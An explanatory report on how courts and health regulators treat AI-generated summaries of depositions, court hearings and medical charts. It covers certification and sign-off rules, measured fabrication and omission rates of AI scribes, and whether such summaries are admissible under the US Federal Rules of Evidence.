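# AI-generated summaries of depositions, hearings and medical records: their legal and evidentiary status

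## What counts as the record, and where a summary stands

Lawyers, judges, officials and clinicians now often work from AI-generated summaries of sworn testimony, court hearings, case files and conversations between doctors and patients. A summary of two or three pages may cover a source of hundreds. Courts and health regulators have long had rules about which record of a proceeding or treatment is authoritative, but most of those rules concern transcripts and signed notes, and they predate software that could summarise either.

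In practice, a summary can still gain a standing that no rule gives it. Suppose a lawyer drafts a motion from a deposition summary, the opposing lawyer answers the motion, and the judge rules on the two filings. If none of them opened the transcript, the summary has served as the de facto record of what the witness said. The central question is what legal consequences follow when people act on a summary and nobody reads the source.

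### Depositions

A deposition is questioning under oath, usually held before trial and outside the courtroom. Lawyers use it to find out what a witness knows and to get the witness's account on record, so that they can confront the witness at trial if the story changes. Sometimes the deposition is used in place of live testimony when a witness does not testify in person.

Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs oral depositions in US federal courts. A deposition is limited to one day of seven hours unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. An officer, usually a court reporter, puts the witness under oath. The officer, or someone acting in the officer's presence and under their direction, records the testimony by audio, video or stenography (machine shorthand). When a lawyer objects to a question, the officer notes the objection and the witness normally answers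 anyway, so a deposition transcript contains a good deal that a judge may later exclude.

The officer's certificate makes the transcript authoritative. Under Rule 30(f), the officer must certify in writing that the witness took the oath and that the deposition accurately records the testimony. The officer then seals the deposition and sends it to the lawyer who arranged for it, who must protect it against loss and tampering. The officer also keeps the stenographic notes or a copy of the recording, so the transcript can be checked later. James Publishing's *Handling Federal Discovery*, a guide for practising lawyers, warns that a transcript without the certificate may be unusable.

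Under Rule 30(e), if the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness has 30 days to review the transcript or recording after being notified that it is available. A witness who wants changes "in form or substance" signs a statement listing them and the reasons, and the officer attaches the changes to the certificate. Some states go further, including Tennessee, where the transcript goes to the witness for review unless the witness and the parties waive that step (Tennessee Rule of Civil Procedure 30.05).

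Judges disagree about how much a witness may change deposition testimony, but a later version does not replace the original answer. Ruehlmann (2012), in *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination*, described some courts that let witnesses make any change, even a contradictory one, and stricter courts that accept only corrections of transcription errors. Where a court accepts a change of substance, the original answer stays in the record beside the new one and the jury can weigh both, as the Federal Bar Association (2019) explained. The same article reported that most federal appeals courts to consider the point had refused to let witnesses contradict their testimony this way, a position it described as hard to reconcile with the wording of the rule but defensible given fairness and the purpose of depositions.

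Rule 30 contains nothing comparable for summaries. The officer's certificate covers the deposition, and the witness's right of review covers "the transcript or recording". If a summary garbles a witness's testimony, the witness has no right under Rule 30(e) to correct the summary, and may never learn that it exists.

### Court hearings

In federal district courts, § 753 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Reporters*, requires a verbatim recording of every criminal proceeding in open court, and of other proceedings in open court unless the parties agree otherwise with the judge's approval. The reporter certifies the original notes or recording and files them with the clerk, who must keep them for at least ten years. When a party or a judge asks for a transcript, the reporter produces and certifies one. Appeals depend on the transcript because the appeal judges were not in the courtroom. The party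 bringing the appeal must order it and pay for it.

Under Section 753(b), courts treat a certified transcript as "prima facie" correct, meaning correct until someone shows otherwise. In *United States v. Carter* (1965), the Second Circuit read "prima facie" as implying that a trial judge may correct a transcript that departs from what happened. Section 753(b) also provides that only transcripts made from the certified records count as official.

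The statute permits shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording "or any other method", subject to regulations and the judge's approval, but a reporter "or other individual designated to produce the record" must certify the result. The National Court Reporters Association's *Policies and Procedures Manual* goes further, maintaining that AI and speech recognition cannot replace a trained, certified and impartial human in creating the official record. The association represents the people whose work is at stake, and its position is not law, but the statute's wording supports it on the narrower point that a person must certify the record.

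Federal courts also give no official standing to a "realtime unedited transcript", the draft that appears on screens during a hearing or that the reporter delivers immediately afterwards. An older edition of the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, the federal courts' policy manual, required a label on every page of such a draft and prohibited certification. One federal court's *Realtime Court Reporting Procedures* forbade lawyers to file any part of the draft for any reason and said they were not meant to use it to challenge a witness in later proceedings. If a trained reporter's word-for-word draft has no official standing before certification, it is difficult to see how a condensed version could have any.

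### Medical charts

A medical chart is the file of notes, orders, test results and other records of a patient's care. Clinicians use it to continue one another's treatment, insurers to decide whether to pay, and lawyers to argue about what happened. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a US hospital's chart to justify admission and continued hospitalisation, support the diagnosis, and describe the patient's progress. The person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must also date, time and "authenticate" the entry about it, on paper or electronically.

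The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, covers the authentication of record entries in its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). A hospital needs a method that requires each author to take a specific action to verify that an entry is accurate and is theirs or their responsibility. A doctor may not authenticate an entry that the doctor cannot yet review, for instance because nobody has transcribed it. A hospital also may not treat an entry as approved because the doctor failed to reject it by a deadline. Once an entry is authenticated, the hospital must be able to show how its system prevents alteration. For corrections, Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from a company that administers Medicare claims, calls for a reliable way to identify the original content, the modified content,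 and the date and author of each change.

A doctor need not type a note to be its author. Many doctors employ scribes, and according to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), the doctor's signature authenticates a scribe's entry and the record need not identify the scribe. A July 2025 update extended this to software. *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reported that clinicians must sign records transcribed by artificial intelligence or dictation software. This includes notes from AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note for the clinician to check and sign.

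Unlike a transcript, a clinical note is already a summary. A participant in the visit writes or adopts it, and the federal standard requires sufficient information rather than the exact words spoken. An AI-drafted summary of a medical visit can therefore become the official record once it is signed, whereas an AI summary of a deposition does not displace the certified transcript. The accuracy of the note depends heavily on the clinician's review. CMS accepts a computer key or code as authentication, which shows that somebody approved the entry but not how carefully they read it. If the provider has also discarded the audio, there may be little to check the note against except the memories of the clinician and the patient.

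### How much judgment each text contains

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness when she left a warehouse, and she answers, "Four. No, I think it was, it was after four, because the trucks had gone."

A verbatim transcript keeps the false first answer, the "I think" and the trucks. The current Judicial Conference guide requires reporters to transcribe grammatical errors, misstatements and changes of thought as spoken, and to keep even material the judge has ordered struck. Reporters exercise a little judgment over stutters and "uhms", which they normally leave out but must keep whenever omitting them could change the meaning. Gestures such as a nod appear only as short notes in parentheses, and the lawyers or the judge are responsible for pointing them out.

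An edited transcript is tidied or cut further. The editor might drop the repeated "it was" or remove pages where nothing significant happened, but the remaining words are still the witness's own.

A summary might read, "Witness left after 4 p.m." That is a fair report of the answer, but whoever wrote it decided that the hesitation did not matter, that the first answer did not count, and that nobody would need the reason. In a case about when the trucks departed, leaving out the reason would be a serious omission. An AI system makes the same kinds of selections, and its summary may also contain fabrications, which are statements that nothing in the source supports. A suspicious reader can look up a fabricated statement, but nothing in the summary marks an omission, so finding one generally means reading the source.

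An analysis adds conclusions, such as "The witness is unsure of her departure time, and the gate log contradicts her." A reader cannot verify that conclusion from the transcript alone, because it depends on other evidence and on how the analyst interprets that evidence. People and products often mix summary and analysis in one document. Even a word like "admitted" or "evaded" adds some analysis to an otherwise plain summary.

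### Deposition summaries before AI

Litigators commissioned summaries of depositions long before language models existed. A trade article on the legal commentary site JD Supra describes the usual formats. Some condense the transcript in order; others give brief highlights, collect everything said on one issue or date, or compare several witnesses on a single topic. Lawyers used them to prepare for later depositions and trial, spot inconsistencies, and report to clients. Nearly all carried page-line references, which show exactly where the testimony appears in the transcript.

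They were slow to make. According to the same article, an experienced paralegal needs eight hours or more to summarise 200 pages. Rule 30 lets each side take ten depositions before it needs the court's permission or the other side's agreement. At 200 pages each, those would take some 80 hours to summarise. The article's estimate is only a rough guide, because it is a single source and recommends AI as the cheaper alternative. But when a paralegal wrote the summary, someone on the legal team had read the whole transcript, whereas an AI summary can be produced without anyone doing so.

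Some judges have required lawyers to use summaries at trial. In a malpractice case over gall bladder surgery, a trial judge in Wisconsin barred lawyers from reading more than five pages of any deposition to the jury and told them to write narrative summaries instead. The patient's lawyer objected to summarising at all, and the judge excluded the deposition testimony of two doctors. In *Oostendorp v. Khanna*, Judge Flaum (1991) upheld the order for the federal appeals court, reasoning that trial judges may control how parties present evidence and that requiring a party to summarise is not inherently unfair. Flaum noted that the result could differ if a judge applied the page limit too rigidly.

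On the Northern District of Indiana's *Judge Lund* page, the judge still urges parties to agree on a summary of any deposition that would take more than thirty minutes to read or play to the jury, and calls an agreed summary "far better" than video. If a party reads or plays a deposition, the judge wants a transcript for the record.

Both arrangements let the opposing party check the summary. In the Wisconsin court it could respond to the summary, and in Indiana it has to agree to the text. The opposing party can consult the transcript and has a strong incentive to object to any distortion. A summary that a lawyer reads privately doesn't get this scrutiny.

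### Hearsay, authentication, expert testimony and sign-off

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The Seventh Circuit's *Lovelace v. McKenna* (2018) restates the general rule that such statements are inadmissible, though there are many exceptions. A summary of testimony complicates matters because it adds a second layer, an account of what the witness said, to the witness's own words.

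In the law of evidence, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. It does not establish that the contents are true, so a party can authenticate a letter whose contents are false. In Medicare's rules, authentication means that a clinician adopts an entry in the chart and vouches for its accuracy.

Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, while an expert witness may give opinions based on specialised knowledge if the judge finds the expert's methods reliable enough. The other side can then cross-examine the expert about those methods. Software that selects the important parts of a deposition also exercises a kind of judgment, but the other side cannot question it under oath.

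In a sign-off, a named person adopts a text as their own. A reporter does this by certifying a transcript, a clinician by signing a note, and a lawyer by signing a court filing. The signer need not have written the text, but becomes responsible for it.

The court-reporting company Veritext sells Smart Summary, an AI-generated abstract of a transcript. It arrives with the certified transcript as a draft in an editable Word file. Veritext stresses that professional reporters create the record and certify its accuracy. Rule 30 does not extend that certificate to the summary, so no one has signed off on the summary until someone adopts it, for example when a lawyer signs a motion that repeats it.

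## How AI summaries are made and how often they are wrong

An AI summary of a medical visit usually starts from an audio recording, whereas a deposition summary more often starts from a transcript that a court reporter has already certified, leaving fewer steps where the software can make errors. Most of the careful measurements of accuracy come from medicine, so they reflect errors in both transcription and summarization and apply only partly to legal work.

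*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians who use AI scribes how the software produces a medical note. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into text, and other software identifies who said what. A language model then drafts a note in the required format, and the clinician reviews it. Each stage works from the output of the previous one, not the conversation itself, so an early mistake passes into later stages and the language model may write it up in good clinical prose.

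### From sound to transcript

An audio recording doesn't capture information that nobody says aloud. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects AI accuracy in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either the full video or only the sound. Across 100 test interviews, the model got 98% of 2,160 details right from video and 81% from sound alone. It omitted 10 details with video and 358 with sound alone. Accuracy fell most for the strength and form of a medicine, which the model got right 28% of the time from sound alone, presumably because people hold up the box without reading out the label.

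The experiment probably overstates how much is usually lost, since every simulated patient had boxes to show and the researchers had tuned their instructions on video. But the same kind of information is lost when a doctor feels a lump without mentioning it, or when a witness says "here" while pointing to her shoulder.

Speech recognition then converts the sound into the words that fit it best. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports that at a cardiology clinic in Amsterdam, the heart drug nebivolol was transcribed as "patient rapporteert geen lol", Dutch for "patient reports no fun", and the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", or plant care. Anyone who reads the note will catch those errors, but a plausible error is more dangerous. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology for dentists, describes a test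 of ten speech recognition systems on dictated orthodontic notes. One system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

Good average accuracy offers limited protection against serious errors. The standard measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and added words relative to a correct transcript. Professional human transcribers score about 6%, according to O'Kane and colleagues, and the best commercial system in the orthodontic test scored 5.4%. But the measure gives "the" the same weight as "no". Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe a case in which older dictation software wrote "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", and the patient underwent an unnecessary procedure.

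O'Kane and colleagues report that systems also often misheard or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", either of which might be a patient's entire answer to a question about allergies. They found higher error rates for non-native English speakers, and for Black patients than for white patients.

Identifying who spoke, which engineers call diarization, remains difficult. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on speech as a replacement for the keyboard, gives error rates of 10–20% for spontaneous, overlapping conversation, even in leading systems. Checking is slow because the text alone does not reveal the mistake, so someone has to find the passage in the recording, if it still exists, and listen. In two typical errors Kuhn describes, a clinician's question becomes the patient's statement, and a relative's illness becomes the patient's own. The reporter has already identified the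 speakers in a certified deposition transcript, but a language model can still confuse them when summarising it.

### From transcript to summary

The language model writes the draft by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text and adding it. Its predictions depend on the transcript, the formatting instructions, and patterns learned from its training text. The software has to omit most of the conversation at this stage, so the typical error is omitting something it should have kept.

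An AI summary can also stress the wrong part of a conversation, or add what such conversations usually include even though nobody said it. In an Australian hospital trial (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*), one doctor wrote that the AI scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", and another found that it emphasised a patient's more minor problems. In Amsterdam, a patient told a cardiologist about previous cancer treatment, and the draft summary included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

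AI scribe products differ widely in what they include in a note. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that only 35.8% of statements were consistent when several scribes documented the same visit. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that even a single scribe will produce a different note each time from the same visit. Two doctors would also write different notes, but each could explain why they included what they did.

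The format of clinical notes also causes errors. Notes have standard headings and fields, and Healthcare Dive reports that AI scribes are known to fabricate content to fill a template field. An older example comes from Mendel, a clinical AI firm that tested summaries of patient records by GPT-4o and Llama-3, which newer models have since replaced. The firm's cofounder told MDedge that some summaries read "no known drug allergies" for patients who did have allergies. A clinician is less likely to ask about allergies after reading that phrase than after seeing a blank field.

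### Errors that read well

Language models produce fluent text even when the content is wrong. Kuhn warns that a note may get less scrutiny than it needs if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. The lawyer Jennifer Geetter told Healthcare Dive that an AI scribe interprets an unclear remark without flagging it, while a human note-taker would be more "comfortable raising a question".

Confusing a question with an answer is especially serious in a deposition, because lawyers put the facts they want into their questions. Suppose a lawyer asks, "You knew the brakes were failing, didn't you?" and the witness replies that she had heard some complaints. A summary that reads "Witness knew the brakes were failing" presents the lawyer's claim as her testimony. It looks like ordinary testimony, and the word "brakes" appears on the cited page.

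AI-generated medical notes can turn a denial into an admission by dropping one word. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classed 30% of the fabrications in their test as negations, which contradicted what the speakers had said. They considered negations the most worrying type, partly because a later reader who finds two conflicting statements may be unable to tell which is true.

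Summaries also tend to drop expressions of doubt, as happened with the warehouse witness's "I think". *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with finished notes at a Californian hospital system and found doctors putting uncertainty back in. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease".

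Page-line references, which are meant to make a summary easy to check, can also mislead. A language model can generate "112:14–22" as it generates any other text, without looking up the page, unless the software around it does so. A citation to page 340 of a 200-page transcript is obviously wrong. But if the cited passage is real and on the right subject, and the witness was less definite than the summary suggests, a reader will probably have to read the passage to notice the error.

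### How often medical notes are wrong

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared AI scribes with clinicians in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Actors played the patients in five simulated primary care visits. Eleven commercial AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). They scored ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

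The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. For a visit about acute low back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or someone wore a medical mask.

These are poor results for the scribes, but the study leaves much unsettled. Contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual vendors, and NEJM Clinician describes the vendors' names as undisclosed, so a reader cannot tell which models were involved or whether the best scribe came close to the clinicians. The clinicians were not working in a real clinic with the next patient waiting. The raters also scored unedited drafts, but clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before it goes into the chart.

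The software did better in other comparisons. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes made with the Abridge scribe matched those made with human scribes for adults, but not for children. Doctors also wrote more of the text themselves when they used Abridge, so the result may not be due to the software alone. In the Australian trial, at Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' own notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. The scores come from one senior clinician on the project team, who rated 18 pairs of notes.

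Quality scores do not measure how many false statements a note contains. The most quoted figures on false statements come from Asgari and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They used 18 set-ups, varying the instructions and the sequence of steps, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

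Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication. The doctors rated 44% of the fabrications as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%) that the doctors considered relevant enough to include. They rated about 17% of these omissions as major.

The two percentages have different denominators, because the fabrication rate is a share of the note and the omission rate is a share of the whole conversation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. Each note had on average about 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, which is a clearer comparison. Asgari and colleagues concluded that fabrications are more likely to cause harm, which is true when one fabrication is compared with one omission. But the 450 notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major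 fabrications, so a patient was considerably more likely to have something important left out than made up.

Asgari and colleagues tested prompts from their own scribe product on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may well do better, so the figures are more useful for showing patterns in the errors than for estimating the error rate of any tool on sale in late 2026. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, notes that published fabrication rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues' figure) to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies in which only two tested a system on data from outside institutions or populations, and only one analysed risks to patient safety.

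In the Gold Coast trial, the hospital gave an unnamed AI scribe to 100 clinicians for 16 weeks in 2024. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% reported fabrications, and a fifth of those said they occurred frequently. The invented details included medicines, allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. The 47% is the share of respondents who noticed at least one fabrication, not the share of notes that contained one.

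### What a 1.47% rate means for one note

If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and each sentence's risk is independent, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^40). For major fabrications, which affected 0.65% of sentences, the chance is about 23%.

The assumption that errors occur independently is doubtful. A misheard drug name may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan, so that one mistake produces three false sentences. Errors can also cluster in notes made from noisy recordings. The error rate also depends on the set-up. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract a list of facts before writing, 25 notes contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 set-ups. A better prompt, which included an instruction to write "unknown" where information was missing, produced one major fabrication in 25 notes.

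Such clustering concentrates errors in fewer notes. If fabrications always occurred in groups of three, roughly 18% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one, at the same average rate of 1.47%. So 45% is better understood as a high estimate for that average rate than as a prediction. It also excludes omissions, which were more numerous.

### Are human notes any better?

Human-written notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work on the same mock consultations that found about one error and four omissions per note. Their AI-generated notes averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, which looks similar or slightly better, and they argue that careful prompting brought major errors below human levels. The comparison is loose because the two teams may not have counted errors in the same way, and each of the best set-ups was tested on 25 notes.

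In ordinary practice, people may leave a great deal out of records. Topaz and colleagues describe a home nursing study in which the record lacked about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed and 21% of the interventions. Some omissions were reasonable, for instance when a problem was too mild to need recording. O'Kane and colleagues report that in a direct comparison, AI omitted less than clinicians did, but added more extraneous detail and fabricated more.

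A lawyer or insurer who later relies on a doctor's terse note can usually see that it is terse. An AI draft may be fuller but describe an examination that never took place, which is one of the fabrications that Topaz and colleagues list.

### Depositions and long case files

Few tests have used depositions or court transcripts. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, published a comparison of four legal AI tools with a control group of lawyers. Harvey Assistant scored 77.8% on transcript analysis, compared with 53.7% for the lawyers, and 72.1% on summarising documents, compared with 50.3%.

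The results somewhat overstate how well the field's tools perform, because vendors could choose which tasks to enter, as LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) pointed out. LexisNexis also withdrew from every task except legal research after the report was written, and the tools tested are now nearly two years old. Even so, the lawyers' scores are a reason not to treat a human summary as the standard of completeness.

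Long files are harder to summarize. *Gavel* (2026) tested models' summaries of legal cases against a checklist of expected content. Its recall score measures how much of that content the summaries included. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, and they are somewhat shorter on average than English words.

| Model | Recall, shortest files | Recall, longest files | Summary length in words, shortest to longest files |
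|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6 | 47.9 | 405 to 560 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 537 to 567 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 584 to 767 |

The files grew sixteenfold while the summaries hardly grew, which probably explains part of the fall in recall. Precision, the share of included content that was correct, did not fall in the same way. *Gavel* concluded that missing detail was a bigger problem than fabrication. Newer models have replaced all three, and a user can ask for a longer summary, but no model can fit everything from a very long file into 600 words.

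In Asgari and colleagues' test, the model condensed roughly four sentences of conversation into one sentence of notes. A three-page summary of a 200-page deposition transcript condenses more than sixty pages into one, so it must omit far more, and small differences in judgment about relevance will matter more.

No study of deposition summaries seems to have counted errors sentence by sentence, as Asgari and colleagues did. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats fabrication as inherent in the technology and focuses on pointing the reader to omissions and unsupported claims. That seems sensible, but it relies on someone checking the summary.

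### How carefully people review drafts

O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. There is much less evidence on how well review works for notes by AI scribes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart", which is the version with legal effect.

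Guo and colleagues analysed edits to 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Orders for tests and procedures featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medicines in 27%. These details affect care, so the edits were not just stylistic. But the researchers sampled only edited notes. They also had no audio, so they could not tell which edits corrected an error or how many errors remained.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025. Of these, 141 used AI scribes, mostly a product called Heidi Health. Among the users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the doctor was not checking closely, and a survey cannot show which. Most users judged the errors they found to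 be insignificant, minor or moderate, but 14% described them as significant to critical. Users most often reported extra errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%) or the patient had a complicated history (35%).

These answers cover only errors that somebody noticed, and the Gold Coast figures suggest that users may miss many. Half the participants used the scribe in two or fewer consultations a week. Someone who used it in two a week would have received about 32 notes over the trial, and at Asgari and colleagues' average rate those notes would contain around 13 fabrications. Yet more than half of the survey respondents reported none. It is at least as plausible that users overlooked fabrications as that the product was better than the 2023 model or that the two groups understood fabrication differently.

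The trial's report also states that clinicians accepted 58% of the AI text without changes. This figure is based on word overlap between 21 drafts and the final notes, not on the share of drafts that doctors signed unchanged. Speaking about what would happen once colleagues got used to the tool, one of the doctors said, "I know that busy doctors don't check things".

The obvious reason is the time that checking takes. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 26 patients a day, as many of the surveyed GPs do, would spend nearly two hours a day editing. Another Gold Coast doctor said double-checking could take as long as writing the note. Meijer and de Jong, who reported about 30% less documentation time per visit at their clinic, used to scan junior doctors' notes quickly before signing.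 They found this unsafe with AI drafts and concluded that every line needs reading.

Links from a summary to its source can make checking faster. In a 2025 pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on linked summaries of patients' charts often finished their review sooner without losing accuracy. Links do not help with omissions, though. A clinician who spoke with the patient that morning or a lawyer who attended the deposition may remember what the summary left out, but a judge or colleague who receives only the summary cannot check it against memory.

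## Whether a summary can be admitted under existing evidence rules

Suppose a pressure valve fails at a factory and an injured worker sues the company. At a deposition, the worker's lawyer asks a technician from an outside maintenance firm whether she inspected the valve that morning. She answers, "Not that I recall." An AI summary of the transcript reads, "Witness did not inspect the valve," and cites the correct page and line.

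Her answer leaves open the possibility that she inspected the valve and forgot, but the summary does not. The worker's lawyer would want the jury to see the summary, and the company's lawyer would object.

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal trials, the objection should succeed if the worker offers the summary to prove what the technician said, because the transcript is easy to produce and more reliable. But the rules allow other uses, and in some of them the summary can affect a case without the jury seeing it. Most objections would no longer apply if both sides agreed on the summary's text, but the company has no reason to agree to this one.

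Few rulings directly address whether AI-generated summaries can be admitted. One witness, in testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing on the evidence rules, reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Lawyers therefore have to argue from rulings about older software, police notes and interpreters.

### Why the transcript or recording comes first

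Rule 1002, often called the best evidence rule, requires a party who wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph to produce the original, although an accurate copy will usually do. The rule does not prevent someone who attended a deposition from describing what the witness said, because they would be reporting an event rather than the content of a document. A summary that software produced from the transcript alone can only be evidence of what the transcript contains, and Rule 1002 requires the transcript to prove that.

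Under the exceptions in Rule 1004, a party may use other evidence of the content if all the originals are lost or destroyed, unless that party lost or destroyed them in bad faith. It may also do so if no court process can obtain an original, if the opposing party has it and fails to produce it after notice, or if the content matters only to a side issue. These exceptions will rarely help with a deposition, because the officer keeps the stenographic notes or a copy of the recording.

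Rule 1004 matters more for a workplace interview on a video call, where the meeting software may write a summary and then delete the audio. The rule does not rank substitutes for the original, so a poor summary satisfies it as well as a good one, and the judge must address the summary's faults under other rules. Whether automatic deletion amounts to bad faith would presumably depend on why the party chose that setting and whether it expected a lawsuit.

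A criminal case in Michigan shows why judges prefer the recording. Prosecutors supplied an AI-generated transcript of a police interview in which the suspect appeared to say, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the audio and heard the suspect ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Police must stop an interview when a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer, but not when the reference is ambiguous. Berg found no clear request and refused to suppress the interview, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026), which quotes the order in *United States v. Smith*.

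The prosecutors had provided the transcript only to make the audio easier to follow, so Berg did not have to decide whether it was admissible. But one wrong word in the transcript had made a question read as a demand, and without the recording Berg would have had little basis for correcting it.

In *Black v. City of San Diego*, a plaintiff wanted to video 13 depositions and have AI software transcribe them, with a notary and videographer certifying the results. The plaintiff estimated this would cut the cost of each deposition from $4,000 to $1,500. The city objected to the AI transcription, citing accuracy and confidentiality. *Court says that party cannot use AI instead of a human stenographer* (internetcases, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge refused permission and the district judge upheld the refusal, calling the method untested and raising concerns about the handling of confidential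 material. Judges have discretion over how parties record depositions, so another judge could still approve a method with a better track record.

A human reporter's certification does not guarantee an error-free transcript either. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* describes a July 2026 footnote in which an Indiana judge, Paul Felix, noted errors in an official transcript that looked like the work of AI transcription and warned that proofreading was the reporter's job. If the valve transcript contained such an error, comparing it with the summary would not reveal it, and somebody would have to check the recording or the reporter's notes.

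### Summaries of voluminous material

Rule 1006 offers the best chance of getting a summary admitted as evidence in its own right. It covers writings, recordings or photographs too voluminous for a court to examine conveniently. The party offering the summary must make the originals or copies available to the other parties, and the judge may order that party to bring them to court. Since December 2024, judges have been able to admit the summary whether or not the underlying material is in evidence. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024) explains that this change settled a disagreement among the federal appeals courts.

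The valve summary is a poor fit. A 200-page transcript may be voluminous, but the dispute is over a four-word answer that a lawyer can read aloud in seconds. The summary also has to prove the content of the transcript, and it gets this answer wrong, which the company's lawyer could show by reading the cited lines.

The worker would have a better argument in a case with sixty depositions, for instance if the lawyer wanted a table showing which witnesses remembered an inspection. But the table would still have to be based on admissible testimony, and it would need a witness who could vouch for it. The plaintiffs in *Jenkins v. CACI, Inc.*, a 2023 order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, met neither requirement. They had condensed a company's audit data into pivot tables, which are summaries that spreadsheet software produces from larger tables, to oppose the company's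 request for judgment without a trial.

Judge Stephen Friot refused to consider the tables. A party using Rule 1006 generally needs testimony from the person who prepared the summary or supervised its preparation. In *Jenkins* that person was the plaintiffs' lead lawyer. The lawyer was not on their witness list, and professional rules generally bar a lawyer from being both advocate and witness at the same trial. The plaintiffs also failed to show that the underlying data was admissible. Friot quoted an earlier warning that a summary must not become "a means of avoiding rules governing the admission of evidence such as hearsay". The order predates the 2024 amendment, which does not appear to have relaxed either requirement.

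The requirement for a witness may be the harder one for AI summaries to meet. Whoever ran the software can testify about which transcript they uploaded and what instructions they gave, but they cannot explain why the model turned "Not that I recall" into "did not inspect". A paralegal who had compared every line with the transcript could testify that the summary was accurate, and it would then matter much less that AI wrote the first draft. In a small firm, however, the trial lawyer may have run the software alone, which recreates the problem in *Jenkins*.

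### Slides and a witness's memory

A lawyer might instead show the summary on a slide during closing argument, as an illustrative aid under Rule 107, which also took effect in December 2024. The judge weighs how much the aid helps the jury understand the evidence against dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion and delay. The aid is not evidence, and the jury does not take it into the deliberation room unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. The lawyer must enter it into the record when practicable.

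A slide reading "Did not inspect the valve" would be hard to defend as an aid to understanding testimony that was less definite. The company's lawyer would have to notice the problem, though, and quickly if the slide appeared without warning. Quoting the answer and giving the page number on the slide would avoid the dispute. An accurate AI timeline of the morning's events would also be a natural use of Rule 107, since it would only organise proof supplied by a witness or transcript.

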